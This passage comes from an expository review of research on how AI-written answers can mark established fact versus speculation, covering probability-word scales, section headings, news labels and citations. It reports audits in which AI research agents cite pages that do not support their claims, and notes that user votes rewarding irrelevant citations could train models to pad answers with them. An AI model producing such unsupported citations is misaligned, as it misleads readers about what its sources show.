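overlap = (lower of the two upper ends − higher of the two lower ends) ÷ (higher of the two upper ends − lower of the two lower ends)

Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, while the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points (5 to 15) and together cover 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap score is 10/19, or 52.6%. If the ranges do not meet, the score is negative.

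| Where the key was | Average overlap | Best estimate inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |
| Shown on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| In a linked table | 39% | 64% |
| No key | 32% | 59% |

The linked table and the mouse-over display helped little, mainly because people did not use them. Only 47% of those with the link clicked it, and they opened the table for an average of two statements out of eight. A similar share (46%) said they had used the mouse-over display, and they used it for an average of 4.5 statements. The researchers had already added instructions pointing out the display, because only 4 of 12 people in a pilot had noticed it. Among people who opened the table or display at least once, overlap rose to 44% for the table and 49% for the display, still far below the 66% for brackets.

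Mandel and Irwin object to how Wintle and colleagues scored overlap, because it penalises readers for being precise. If the official range for "even chance" is 40–60% and a reader answers 45–55%, the reader has understood the phrase but scores only 50%. Mandel and Irwin prefer to measure the share of the reader's own range that lies inside the official one. That reader would then score 100%, and the reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% would score 10/14, or 71%, instead of 52.6%. When they rescored Wintle and colleagues' data this way, agreement rose in all four groups, but the effect of the format did not depend on the measure.

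So the 66% does not necessarily mean that readers misunderstood a third of what they read. The evidence that brackets help is stronger, and the advantage also appears in the best estimates, which do not depend on how a range is scored. But readers with brackets could copy the numbers from the screen, so the experiment shows that they noticed the definition, not that they would remember what "likely" meant a page later.

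The placement of a structural marker's definition therefore matters a great deal. A chatbot that explained its vocabulary on a help page, or in a key below each answer, would rely on readers to use definitions placed elsewhere, which most readers in these experiments did not do. In the lake reply, "fertiliser likely (65–85%) caused the bloom" would probably work better than "likely" in italics with a key at the end.

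### If the numbers are there, are the words needed?

A defined word may add nothing once its range appears beside it. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, using NATO's five-step scale, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Everyone first saw the scale, but half of those who would later see only words saw it without the numbers. All participants then read an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. It gave the chance that half would survive, or that half would die, as a word, a word with its range, or a range alone.

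| Format | Overlap, by Mandel and Irwin's measure | Best estimate inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 40% |
| Word and range | 72% | 69% |
| Range only | 75% | 69% |

These figures cover the people who had seen the full scale. Giving the word and the range together helped much more than giving the word alone, but no more than giving the range alone.

Among people who saw only a word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%, so the typical reader barely distinguished two words with opposite meanings, moments after seeing a table that defined them. Nearly a quarter of this group answered exactly 50%, compared with 5.5% of those who saw a word and a range and 2.6% of those who saw only a range. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people cannot easily turn a probability word into a number. The wording of the report may also have contributed.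 Participants read that it was likely or unlikely that *half* of the civilians would survive or die, and without a range "half" was the only proportion in the sentence. But the words did worse than the ranges even after the researchers excluded everyone who had answered about 50%.

The experiment also shows that getting people to look at a key is not enough. Participants could reopen the scale just before giving their estimates. Those who reopened it agreed better with the official meaning of a word, but they still did worse than people who had the range in the sentence. Putting numbers in the key also helped little. Without them, people's best estimates were about as good, and overlap fell only from 40% to 33%.

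Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations should give numbers instead of words. They also warn that readers may misunderstand a range in brackets. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word "likely", but a reader may take it as the analyst's estimate for this particular event. In the lake reply, "likely (65–85%)" could make a guess based on the timing of the rain look calculated.

In this experiment, people with poorer numeracy agreed less well with the official meanings of the words, so the usual claim that words help readers who are bad with numbers seems weak. The other usual defence, that words suit vague evidence, is stronger. A range alone may convey the intended probability, but someone still has to produce that probability, and for the golf course nobody has any basis for one. Organisations can get used to numbers, though. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence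 unit that put figures beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first because they feared the figures would look like scientific measurements, but they grew accustomed to them.

These experiments all measured whether readers could report the probability that the writer intended, but none measured discrimination, which is whether readers can use the hedges to tell claims apart. Readers can't do that if they take "likely" and "unlikely" to mean the same thing, but readers who understand both words perfectly still have to decide whether to believe the writer.

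### Taking the definitions from readers

Committees wrote most of these vocabularies without asking readers what the words mean to them. Readers may ignore the definitions because they don't match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tested this idea in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015) by basing definitions on that existing usage.

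They took the numbers more than 300 Americans had given for the IPCC's four main phrases and placed the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where people were equally inclined to use either. One version used only each person's best estimate, and the other also used the lowest and highest values the person would accept for the phrase. Here is the second version beside the official one.

| Phrase | IPCC | Built from readers' usage |
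|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues then checked both keys against the answers of British and Australian readers. In Britain, 50% of best estimates fell inside the new ranges and 27% inside the IPCC's. In Australia, the figures were 45% and 25%. These readers had been able to consult the IPCC's table but had never seen the new one, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the IPCC.

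The method did even better with professionals. Ho and colleagues built a key from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. The British analysts' answers fell inside its ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for an American official list and 56% for the list used by Britain's own Defence Intelligence. The two official lists had different numbers for every phrase, even though the two countries share intelligence.

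Part of the improvement comes from making the ranges wider. "Very likely" covers 25 points in the new climate key and 10 in the IPCC's, so more answers will fall inside the range however people interpret the phrase. The new key also lets a writer call an event "likely" when its chance is only 45%, which is odd because the event will probably not happen. About half of the British and Australian answers still fell outside the ranges, because fitting a key to the average reader does not make readers agree with each other.

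Ho and colleagues also caution that no list of hedging terms will suit every subject. "Unlikely" may mean one thing for the side effects of a common painkiller and another for those of an experimental treatment for a fatal disease. An intelligence agency can write a list for its own field, but a general chatbot answers questions in many fields.

A visual scale might seem a better choice than words if readers cannot agree on what the words mean. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) tested both on 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw charts in which lines linked twelve people to an insurgent group. An English probability phrase, the darkness of the line or its thickness showed the chance that each person belonged to the group, and participants estimated that chance as a percentage.

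The researchers measured how closely the estimates followed the intended probabilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72, and only the difference between words and thickness was significant. People were also more consistent with words, giving the same answer to a repeated item 84% of the time, compared with 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness.

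Nobody told the participants which way the visual scales ran, and 19% did not take darker lines to mean a higher probability. The scores don't reflect this because the researchers counted either direction as correct. A reader who took the shading backwards would be badly misled, so words probably have a larger advantage than the scores suggest, at least where there is no legend.

For the same phrase, the highest and lowest estimates were on average 64 percentage points apart, and the visual scales were not significantly better. "Remote chance", which officially means no more than 5%, had a median estimate of 30%. The participants were not native English speakers, which may partly explain these results, but neither are many of a chatbot's readers.

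### Words for the quality of the evidence

All the scales so far define words by probability, so they have the same weakness as percentage scores when used to mark speculation. If the key defines "possible" as 20–50%, calling the golf-course claim "possible" gives a probability estimate for a claim that lacks evidence.

Some vocabularies describe the evidence instead of giving a probability. Kent quotes one that analysts of aerial photographs used in the 1960s. They called a building a "suspect" missile store, for example, if there were some signs of that function but not enough to be at all certain. They called it "possible" if that function was reasonable and likelier than the alternatives, and "probable" if the evidence was strong and the alternatives looked doubtful. Kent disliked the list because its "possible" meant roughly the same as "probable" in Kent's own table. But its terms showed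 readers what the photographs could support, which a percentage does not.

Medicine has a similar scheme in GRADE, a system that guideline writers use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Under its recommended wording, a treatment "reduces" pain when the certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when moderate and "may reduce" it when low. When the certainty is very low, the recommended wording is that the evidence is very uncertain.

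Adapted to the lake, such a scheme would let the AI state flatly that phosphorus feeds algae. The AI would mark the inference about fertiliser with "probably" or "may", depending on how strongly the timing supports it. For the golf course, it would have to say that there is no evidence, which the reader needs to know.

It is more doubtful that readers would understand the middle steps. In GRADE, "probably" describes the evidence, but in ICD 203 the similar word "probable" means a 55–80% chance, and readers can't tell from the word alone which meaning applies. Even intelligence analysts confused confidence with probability, so most readers will presumably take "probably reduces pain" as a statement about the odds. The two ends of the scheme look safer, given how readers responded to plain causal headlines and to full-sentence caveats. But those experiments did not use GRADE's wording, so they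 cannot show how well readers would understand the scheme as a whole.

### How language models interpret the words

A fixed vocabulary in AI-written text also requires the system to use the words with the meanings readers give them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models what probability each of eleven expressions stood for, ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

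As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave nearly identical values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people on "possible", the word that Kent had tried to reserve. The models' average was about 51%, and the human average was about 37%. Some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero, and others take it to mean one near one half. A chatbot that marked its speculation with "possible" would be using the word on the list whose meaning varies most.

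For most of the other words, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's, by an average of about five points across "likely" and "unlikely". If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may therefore think them a little rarer than the model's own number implies. This gap is small compared with the variation among human readers. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 13 points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely".

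Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave it a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four small models missed by more than 26 points, worse than the 25-point error from answering 50 every time. A small model that picks its own probability words may therefore produce hedges that mean very little, even if it has a key.

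These tests covered how the models interpret the words in isolation. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked at how consistently models use hedges when they answer questions, and found a gap there too. They collected average human values for 115 expressions of uncertainty, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 include such expressions in their answers, and checked whether the human values predicted which answers were right. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight tests, but were worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school maths problems.

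Duan and colleagues then gave each expression a value for each model, based on how often the model's answers containing it were right. Ho and colleagues had based their definitions on how readers understood the terms. A chatbot could show readers the value in brackets. But the researchers learned the values from exam-style questions with known answers. If a model's "likely" answers are right 70% of the time on science questions, that rate may not hold for questions about the cause of a bloom in a particular lake.

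## Do separate sections and labels help readers tell fact from speculation?

A defined vocabulary still marks doubtful sentences one at a time, whereas a heading can cover many claims at once. In the version of the lake reply with separate sections, the resident can see from the heading "Speculation" that everything beneath it is speculative, be it one sentence about the golf course or a dozen guesses about farms, septic tanks and geese. The sentences can stay short because they don't need hedges, and the writer doesn't have to find a hedge that avoids swaying the reader for or against the golf course explanation.

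The drawback is that the claim itself has no hedge. The sentence under the heading is just "Most of it came from the new golf course." A resident who skips the heading sees only an unhedged claim, the kind people tend to rely on most. So separation works only if the writer puts each claim under the right heading and readers notice the heading and apply it to the sentences below.

### Separation in intelligence reports, science and essays

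The directive that sets the probability words American analysts use also requires them to distinguish clearly between underlying information, assumptions and judgements. This is the third of its nine "tradecraft standards". ODNI defines assumptions and judgements but not underlying information. The distinction might apply to the lake like this.

| Kind of statement | Definition in the directive | Example |
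|---|---|---|
| Information | None given | The lake turned green ten days after the heaviest rain of the summer. |
| Assumption | A supposition "used to frame or support an argument" | No sewer was leaking at the time. |
| Judgement | A conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions | Fertiliser washed off the surrounding land caused the bloom. |

The golf-course claim does not fit this scheme, because no information supports it as a judgement and the argument about fertiliser does not depend on it. A strict analyst would leave it out, but someone who asks a chatbot for possible causes may want to see the guesses.

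Under the standard, analysts should also state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what happens to the judgement if that assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they should name signs that would change the judgement. For the lake, an analyst might write, "If the county finds a leaking sewer, the fertiliser explanation becomes much weaker." The resident then knows what to check, which a heading or the word "probably" would not show.

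The directive does not prescribe separate sections, and a strict division would fit awkwardly with another of its standards, that reports should put their main message up front. That message is usually a judgement. In the lake reply, too, the answer to the resident's question about why the lake turned green is an inference. If the established facts come first, she has to read about phosphorus and algae before she reaches the answer.

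Scientific papers have a looser version of the same division. By convention, researchers report their findings in the results section and interpret them in the discussion. But they usually restate the main results in the discussion too, so a sentence there can be anything from a repeated measurement to a guess about the mechanism. Readers can infer from the heading that some of the section may be speculative, but not which sentences.

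Some essayists, particularly on the online forum LessWrong, open with a note such as "Epistemic status: a guess after an afternoon's reading". The note covers the whole essay, so it doesn't show readers which claims are uncertain. Ending the lake reply with "Some of this is uncertain" has the same weakness.

Luke Muehlhauser's guide "Reasoning Transparency", written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, recommends that writers indicate how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it, such as close study of the evidence, an expert's opinion or a vague impression. Writers can do most of this within sentences and footnotes, so the result often looks more like careful hedging than like separate sections.

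No well-known experiment shows that any of these conventions leads readers to believe established claims more than speculative ones. However, researchers have tested some of the parts: headings, limitations sections, and labels on news stories.

### What headings are known to improve

Psychologists have mostly studied headings as aids to memory and navigation. In a 1989 review of "text signals", which include headings, summaries and underlining, Robert Lorch concluded that readers remember signalled material better, while their memory for the rest of the text often stays the same. Lorch and colleagues later distinguished several kinds of information a heading can carry. It can name a topic, show where a passage belongs in the outline, or identify the passage's purpose, as "Summary" does.

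"Speculation" would be a heading of that last kind. But such research usually tests whether people can recall a text, outline it or find something in it, none of which requires judging whether the text is true. Even if a heading helps the resident remember the claim about the golf course, that may not help her judge it unless she also remembers which heading it was under.

### A separate section for the doubts

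Medical researchers have tested a related format, the limitations section, which gives the reasons for doubting a claim separately from the claim itself.

Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, ran a randomised trial with 300 clinicians. Each clinician read one of 30 abstracts of systematic reviews, which are studies that pool the research on a treatment. All 30 favoured the treatment. Half of the clinicians saw a version with one or two added sentences on limitations, usually under a heading. One addition said that the pooled trials were small, none was blinded and two had closed early.

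Adding the section barely changed clinicians' confidence in the results, which averaged 4.4 out of 10 with it and 4.6 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to 0.4 points. Clinicians were also about as confident that the treatment could benefit patients with the section as without it.

These readers were unusually expert. All had published clinical trials, and 59% had training in clinical epidemiology. Their average confidence was only 4.6 to begin with, so they may have already suspected the weaknesses the section described. The layout may also have mattered, because the conclusion came after the limitations and repeated the finding without qualification. In the abstract about small and unblinded trials, for example, the conclusion began with the claim that the treatment "significantly increases" the chance of a response.

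Less specialised readers reacted in much the same way. Béchard, Kimmerle and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Information Presentation and Cognitive Dissonance*, had 259 North Americans with university degrees read a summary of research on bicycle helmet laws. Some saw a version with an added paragraph on the studies' weaknesses, such as missing control groups, and a logo to draw attention to it. On average, the paragraph did not make the findings seem more tentative. Few readers can have skipped the page, since the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 70 seconds on it.

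The rating scale may have been part of the problem. Béchard and colleagues also varied whether the summary reported that helmet laws worked or that there was no evidence they did, and this did not change how tentative the findings seemed either.

Both results look inconsistent with the experiments on science news, in which a closing caveat clearly made the researchers seem less confident. But those participants judged the researchers' confidence, whereas Yavchitz and colleagues asked clinicians about their own, and a reader can notice a writer's caution without believing the claim any less.

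The two studies show that putting text under a heading, or even a logo, does not guarantee that it will affect what readers believe. Neither shows that a section headed "Speculation" would fail. Such a section puts the doubtful claim directly under its warning. That warning ought to be easier to apply than one in a limitations section, which readers must connect to a claim elsewhere in the text.

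### How well readers sort statements without labels

News organisations have much more experience with labels, because they have long tried to keep news and opinion apart. Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* describes a 2018 survey in which 5,035 US adults tried to tell five factual statements from five opinions, none of them labelled.

Most people classified at least three of the five statements correctly in each set, but someone guessing by coin toss would get three or more right in a given set half of the time. Politics influenced the answers. On the factual statements, 78% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans got at least three right. Pew classified the claim that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the US economy as an opinion, but 37% of Democrats called it factual, compared with 17% of Republicans.

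In another part of the survey, Pew attached the name of The New York Times, Fox News or USA Today to some statements. Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2018) report in *Tying statements to news outlets had limited impact* that the names made little difference to how people sorted the statements. The one exception was that Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to recognise factual statements as factual when they were attributed to Fox News (77% against 69%).

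The distinction between fact and opinion differs from the one between established fact and speculation. Pew counted a statement as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not it was accurate. The golf-course claim is factual by that definition, because water tests could settle it. A chatbot that labelled the claim "factual" in this sense would mislead people, since survey respondents who called a statement factual overwhelmingly believed it was also accurate.

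### Labels that readers overlook

Many news sites do little to show readers what type of article they are reading. In *Reporters’ Lab study finds poor labeling on news sites*, Iannucci and Adair (2017) report that students at Duke University examined 25 articles from each of 49 American news organisations. Only 20 organisations ever labelled articles by type, such as analysis or review, and 16 of those did so only in their opinion sections.

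In an interview with the American Press Institute, Iannucci praised The Washington Post for consistently labelling opinion, analysis, perspective and review pieces. However, the Post did not label ordinary news, which confused the students. A chatbot that marked only its speculation could cause the same confusion, because readers would not know whether the system had classified an unmarked claim as established or had not classified it at all.

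Many people don't notice labels. *Story labels alone won't restore trust* (Manafy, 2019) describes an experiment by the Center for Media Engagement, a research group, that compared a conventional label above the story, such as "opinion", with a short explanation within the story of what the label meant. Afterwards, the researchers asked readers what they had seen.

| What readers saw | Could not recall whether there was a label | Recalled correctly |
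|---|---|---|
| No label | 63% | 25% |
| Label above the story | 58% | 24% |
| Explanation within the story | 24% | 66% |

Readers remembered conventional labels poorly. Among readers who gave an answer, 57% of those who had seen a label above the story were correct, compared with 87% of those who had seen the explanation. Most people believed the story had been labelled as news. If readers of AI answers make a similar assumption, many who miss a "Speculation" label will take the text for fact.

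Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022), in *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*, seem to report the same research. Across two experiments, labels attracted little attention and did not change how credible the stories seemed. But the explanatory label made readers better at saying which label a story should have. That is closer to telling types of text apart than recall is, because it suggests some readers used the explanation to think about what kind of text they were reading. The advantage of putting the explanation in the story also fits the experiments on probability words, where readers did much better with numbers in brackets than with a separate table.

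### Labels and trust in the source

Andrew Otis found a clearer benefit in two experiments for his dissertation, *The Effects of Opinion Labels on News Source Credibility Online*. In the first, 389 people saw a mock search results page with neutral and slanted headlines from a single news source. Labelling the slanted items as opinion made the source seem significantly more credible, even to people whose politics conflicted with the headlines. The labels seem to have worked by helping readers distinguish news from opinion, so that they blamed the source less for its columnists' views.

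In the second experiment, 275 people saw a news feed with items from several outlets. The labels did not raise credibility, even when they were made more prominent. Otis suspects that people scrolling through a feed pay less attention to where each item comes from than people searching for something. But the experiments also differed in the number of outlets on the page, which may explain the different results instead.

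In the first result, separating opinion from news raised trust in the source, whereas hedging a figure tends to lower trust slightly or leave it unchanged. A chatbot that clearly separated its guesses might similarly keep its reputation when a guess turned out wrong. However, Otis measured the credibility of news outlets, not whether readers believed the right claims, so a "Speculation" section could raise trust in a chatbot even if readers still believed the speculation.

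*Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports research by Cameron Martel and David Rand of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that fact-checkers' warnings on social media posts significantly reduce belief in misinformation, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. These warnings mark particular posts as false. The meaning of a "speculation" label is harder to convey, because readers must understand that a claim lacks support without concluding that it is wrong.

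Labels on whole outlets seem to help less. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* describes a 2020 field experiment that encouraged a random sample of more than 3,000 people to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that shows reliability ratings for news sites. On average, the ratings neither improved the quality of the news people read nor reduced their misperceptions. An outlet's rating, like an epistemic-status note on an essay, leaves readers to work out which claims deserve doubt.

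### Claims that do not stay in their sections

Even if readers notice every heading, the headings will mislead them if each section mixes claims of different status. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026), a study of chart descriptions that AI systems write for blind and partially sighted people, shows how much mixing there can be.

The researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each describe 102 charts under four conditions. Depending on the condition, the model received the image, background material such as data tables and captions, or both. In one condition, the researchers also told the model that background material existed but had been withheld. This produced 1,224 descriptions, each divided into four sections: "Contextual Insights", "Domain-Specific Explanations", "Real-World Significance" and "Other".

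The models also had to label every claim as "direct" if the supplied material stated it or allowed a simple calculation of it, "derived" if they had worked it out from that material, or "speculative" if it came from their general knowledge. The descriptions contained 17,755 labels. The models labelled 73.9% of the claims in "Real-World Significance" as speculative, compared with 13.8% in "Contextual Insights".

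The headings are therefore informative about the claims beneath them. To see how often they would mislead, suppose a reader sees no labels on individual claims and assumes that the chart supports everything in "Contextual Insights" and that everything in "Real-World Significance" is speculative.

| Section | Claims the reader would misjudge | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual Insights | 13.8% | Takes speculation as supported |
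| Real-World Significance | 26.1% | Takes supported claims as speculation |

If the two sections were equally long, the reader would misjudge about one claim in five. The speculative share of "Real-World Significance" ranged from 58.2% to 86.4%, depending on the model and the material it received, so the reader's error rate in that section would range from 13.6% to 41.8%.

These rates come from subject headings, which weren't designed to separate fact from speculation. A model told to write under "Established" and "Speculation" might sort its claims more cleanly. Iannucci similarly pointed out that newspaper readers can easily tell they are in the sports section, but need to know whether a sports story is news or analysis.

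Changing the headings might not be enough, because the models did not reliably follow instructions about what a section should contain. In all four conditions, the prompt instructed them to ground every claim about real-world significance in the background material supplied. Many charts came with no suitable material, and the models filled the section anyway. Even when they had the image and all the available background, they labelled most of their claims in that section as speculative. Telling them that material had been withheld did not make them consistently more cautious.

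The labels are also weaker evidence than you might expect from their number, because the models that wrote the claims also labelled them and nobody checked the labels independently. The researchers did compare the numbers in "direct" claims with the source data where they could, and 77.5% matched. Some mismatches may be harmless. For example, two models counted 342 penguins in a chart whose source table had 344 rows, because the chart left out two birds with missing measurements. But a matching number can also be attached to the wrong category, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 22.5%.

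"Speculative" also has an unusual meaning in this study, because it covers anything the model drew from general knowledge. In a description of a chart of the lake's algae levels, "phosphorus feeds algae" would count as speculative unless the background material mentioned it. Some of the 73.9% may therefore be established facts, which readers would doubt for no good reason if they took the label at face value.

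Readers' doubts do not fit neatly into blocks of text either. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of language models to read long AI answers and highlight whatever seemed uncertain. The participants picked out single words, whole sentences and longer passages, but also relations between statements. One noticed that a text said an object had been observed in 1054 but later said it was first detected in 1968. Either statement might look fine alone, so the contradiction would probably be harder to see if an AI system put the two dates in different sections.

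Separating inferences from the facts that support them causes a similar problem. If the timing of the rain and the effect of phosphorus are in a section called "Established" several paragraphs earlier, the reader has to put the argument about fertiliser back together before judging it. The example at the start of this report avoided this by writing "Inferred from the timing of the rain" in the heading, which works for one inference but not for ten.

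### Hedges and sections in the same experiment

A handful of searches of a preprint archive, a medical database and the wider web found no experiment that directly compared the two methods by giving some readers a text with inline hedges and others the same content in separate sections. One may exist, but for now any claim that sections work better or worse than hedges rests on indirect evidence.

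The closest evidence comes from an experiment on news about COVID-19 vaccines. In *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain*, Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2023) showed US adults an article about a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, on the link between the vaccines' side effects and how well they work. The article either hedged the scientific claims or stated them plainly, and either did or did not describe the study as a preprint. These four versions let the researchers separate the effect of the hedges from the effect of the description.

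Hedging made readers less favourable towards the vaccine, less inclined to get it, and less trusting of both the scientists and the news report. How strongly they reacted depended on their beliefs about medical knowledge and on how much they liked to hear about scientific uncertainty. Describing the study as a preprint had no effect.

The stronger reaction to hedges doesn't necessarily mean they worked better. By April 2021, when the experiment took place, large trials had established that the vaccines prevented illness. The article was about a narrower and much less certain question, what side effects reveal. If hedges on that question made people less willing to be vaccinated, doubt may have spread from a speculative claim to an established one, which is the general distrust that marks are supposed to avoid. Ratcliff and colleagues did not measure belief in each claim separately, so this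 remains a guess.

The preprint description was also a poor substitute for a separate section because it applied to the whole study and did not sort the article's claims. Answers to an open question showed that many participants did not know what a preprint was. Ratcliff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found unreviewed work less credible only after reading an explanation of peer review and a statement that the work had not yet gone through it.

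## Do citations show readers which claims are established?

Chatbots that search the web rely heavily on one structural marker, the citation. A link after a sentence doesn't change the wording, takes up little room and gives the reader a source to check. It might also separate established claims from speculative ones without an extra label, because if most sentences in an answer have a link, a sentence without one looks like the writer's own idea.

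Citations can show readers which claims are established only if cited claims are better supported than uncited ones. Readers must also notice when a citation is missing and treat its absence as a reason for doubt.

The cited version of the lake reply does not meet the first condition. It cites the county's rainfall and water records for a sentence that says when the lake turned green and concludes that fertiliser was the cause. The records can confirm the dates but not the cause. That version also prints "No source" after the golf-course claim. A real chatbot would usually leave out the link, and the resident could easily miss that it was absent.

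### Trust in answers with one citation, five, or random ones

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues asked 303 people to type in ten questions each and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Some people saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address only when someone moved the mouse over it. For about half of the people with citations, the addresses were Google's top results for the text of the answer. For the rest, the researchers picked at random from the addresses for other people's questions.

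Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than those with none.

The random links looked the same as valid ones until someone moved the mouse over them, so it is unclear how they lowered trust. People checked the links this way in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. If those answers accounted for the whole drop, trust in them would have had to fall by nearly three points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Part of the effect may be a chance difference between the groups, especially because the analysis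 treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from different people.

People who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. The experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or whether they were more likely to check answers they already doubted. Checked answers with random citations did not score significantly lower on trust than answers with no citations, so finding an irrelevant source seems to have removed the trust a citation adds without reducing it further. People who found a random link also did not trust later answers any less.

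A much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), also found that citations raise trust. Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one made no significant difference. This is a fairly weak test, because the other links still worked and one bad link is easy to overlook.

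Showing links also raised people's trust in an answer that Google itself had got wrong. The answer, about how governments fight inflation, included measures for fighting deflation (a general fall in prices). It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", and that title alone could have alerted people to the error.

### Votes for answers with more citations

Search Arena is a website where people ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the one they prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in spring 2025 and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it.

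Their analysis gives each feature of an answer a coefficient, β. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched and answer A has x standard deviations more of the feature than answer B, then

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βx))

The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a one-standard-deviation increase in either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

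These are correlations, so voters may have liked something else about the answers with many citations. But the result fits the experiments on trust, where adding a citation increased trust in an answer even if the source was useless.

Researchers judging scientific answers showed a different pattern. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 votes on pairs of answers with citations and controlled for the length of the answers. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while one standard deviation more variety in the sources raised it by 1.8. They measured variety as

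−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to each source. Four citations of one paper score 0, and one citation each of four papers scores 2.

These voters had access to the sources and were used to reading scientific papers, which may explain why extra citations did not impress them. The questions and AI systems also differed from those on Search Arena, so expertise is only one possible explanation.

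AI companies train models on votes like these. If ordinary users reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, the training could teach models to add citations whether or not the sources support the text.

### How often the source supports the claim

Recent audits suggest that many citations in AI research reports fail the first condition. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions and checked whether the links cited in their reports opened, whether the pages were about the same topic as the claims, and whether they supported the specific facts. A language model made the last two judgements. The results for four of the models were as follows.

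| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opens one of these links will nearly always find a page on the right subject. The reader has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence to discover that the page doesn't support the claim.

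When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. GPT-5 Mini produced more citations than any other model in the audit and had the lowest accuracy of the leading companies' models. A report with more citations may therefore be less reliable.

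The scoring may exaggerate the problem. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the audit applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. Some of the failures may therefore be sentences that the citation wasn't meant to cover. Readers face the same ambiguity, since a link at the end of a paragraph could cover the whole paragraph or only its last sentence.

Figures from other audits vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40–80% across AI search engines and research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of web addresses were fabricated. It also describes a benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The audits used different questions and standards, so their figures can't simply be averaged.

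A claim can also go beyond its sources even when they partly support it. Suppose three studies find that fertiliser caused blooms in shallow lakes, and a report cites all three for the sentence "Fertiliser causes blooms in lakes." Each source supports part of the sentence, but none shows that it holds for deep lakes. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, meaning that a conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

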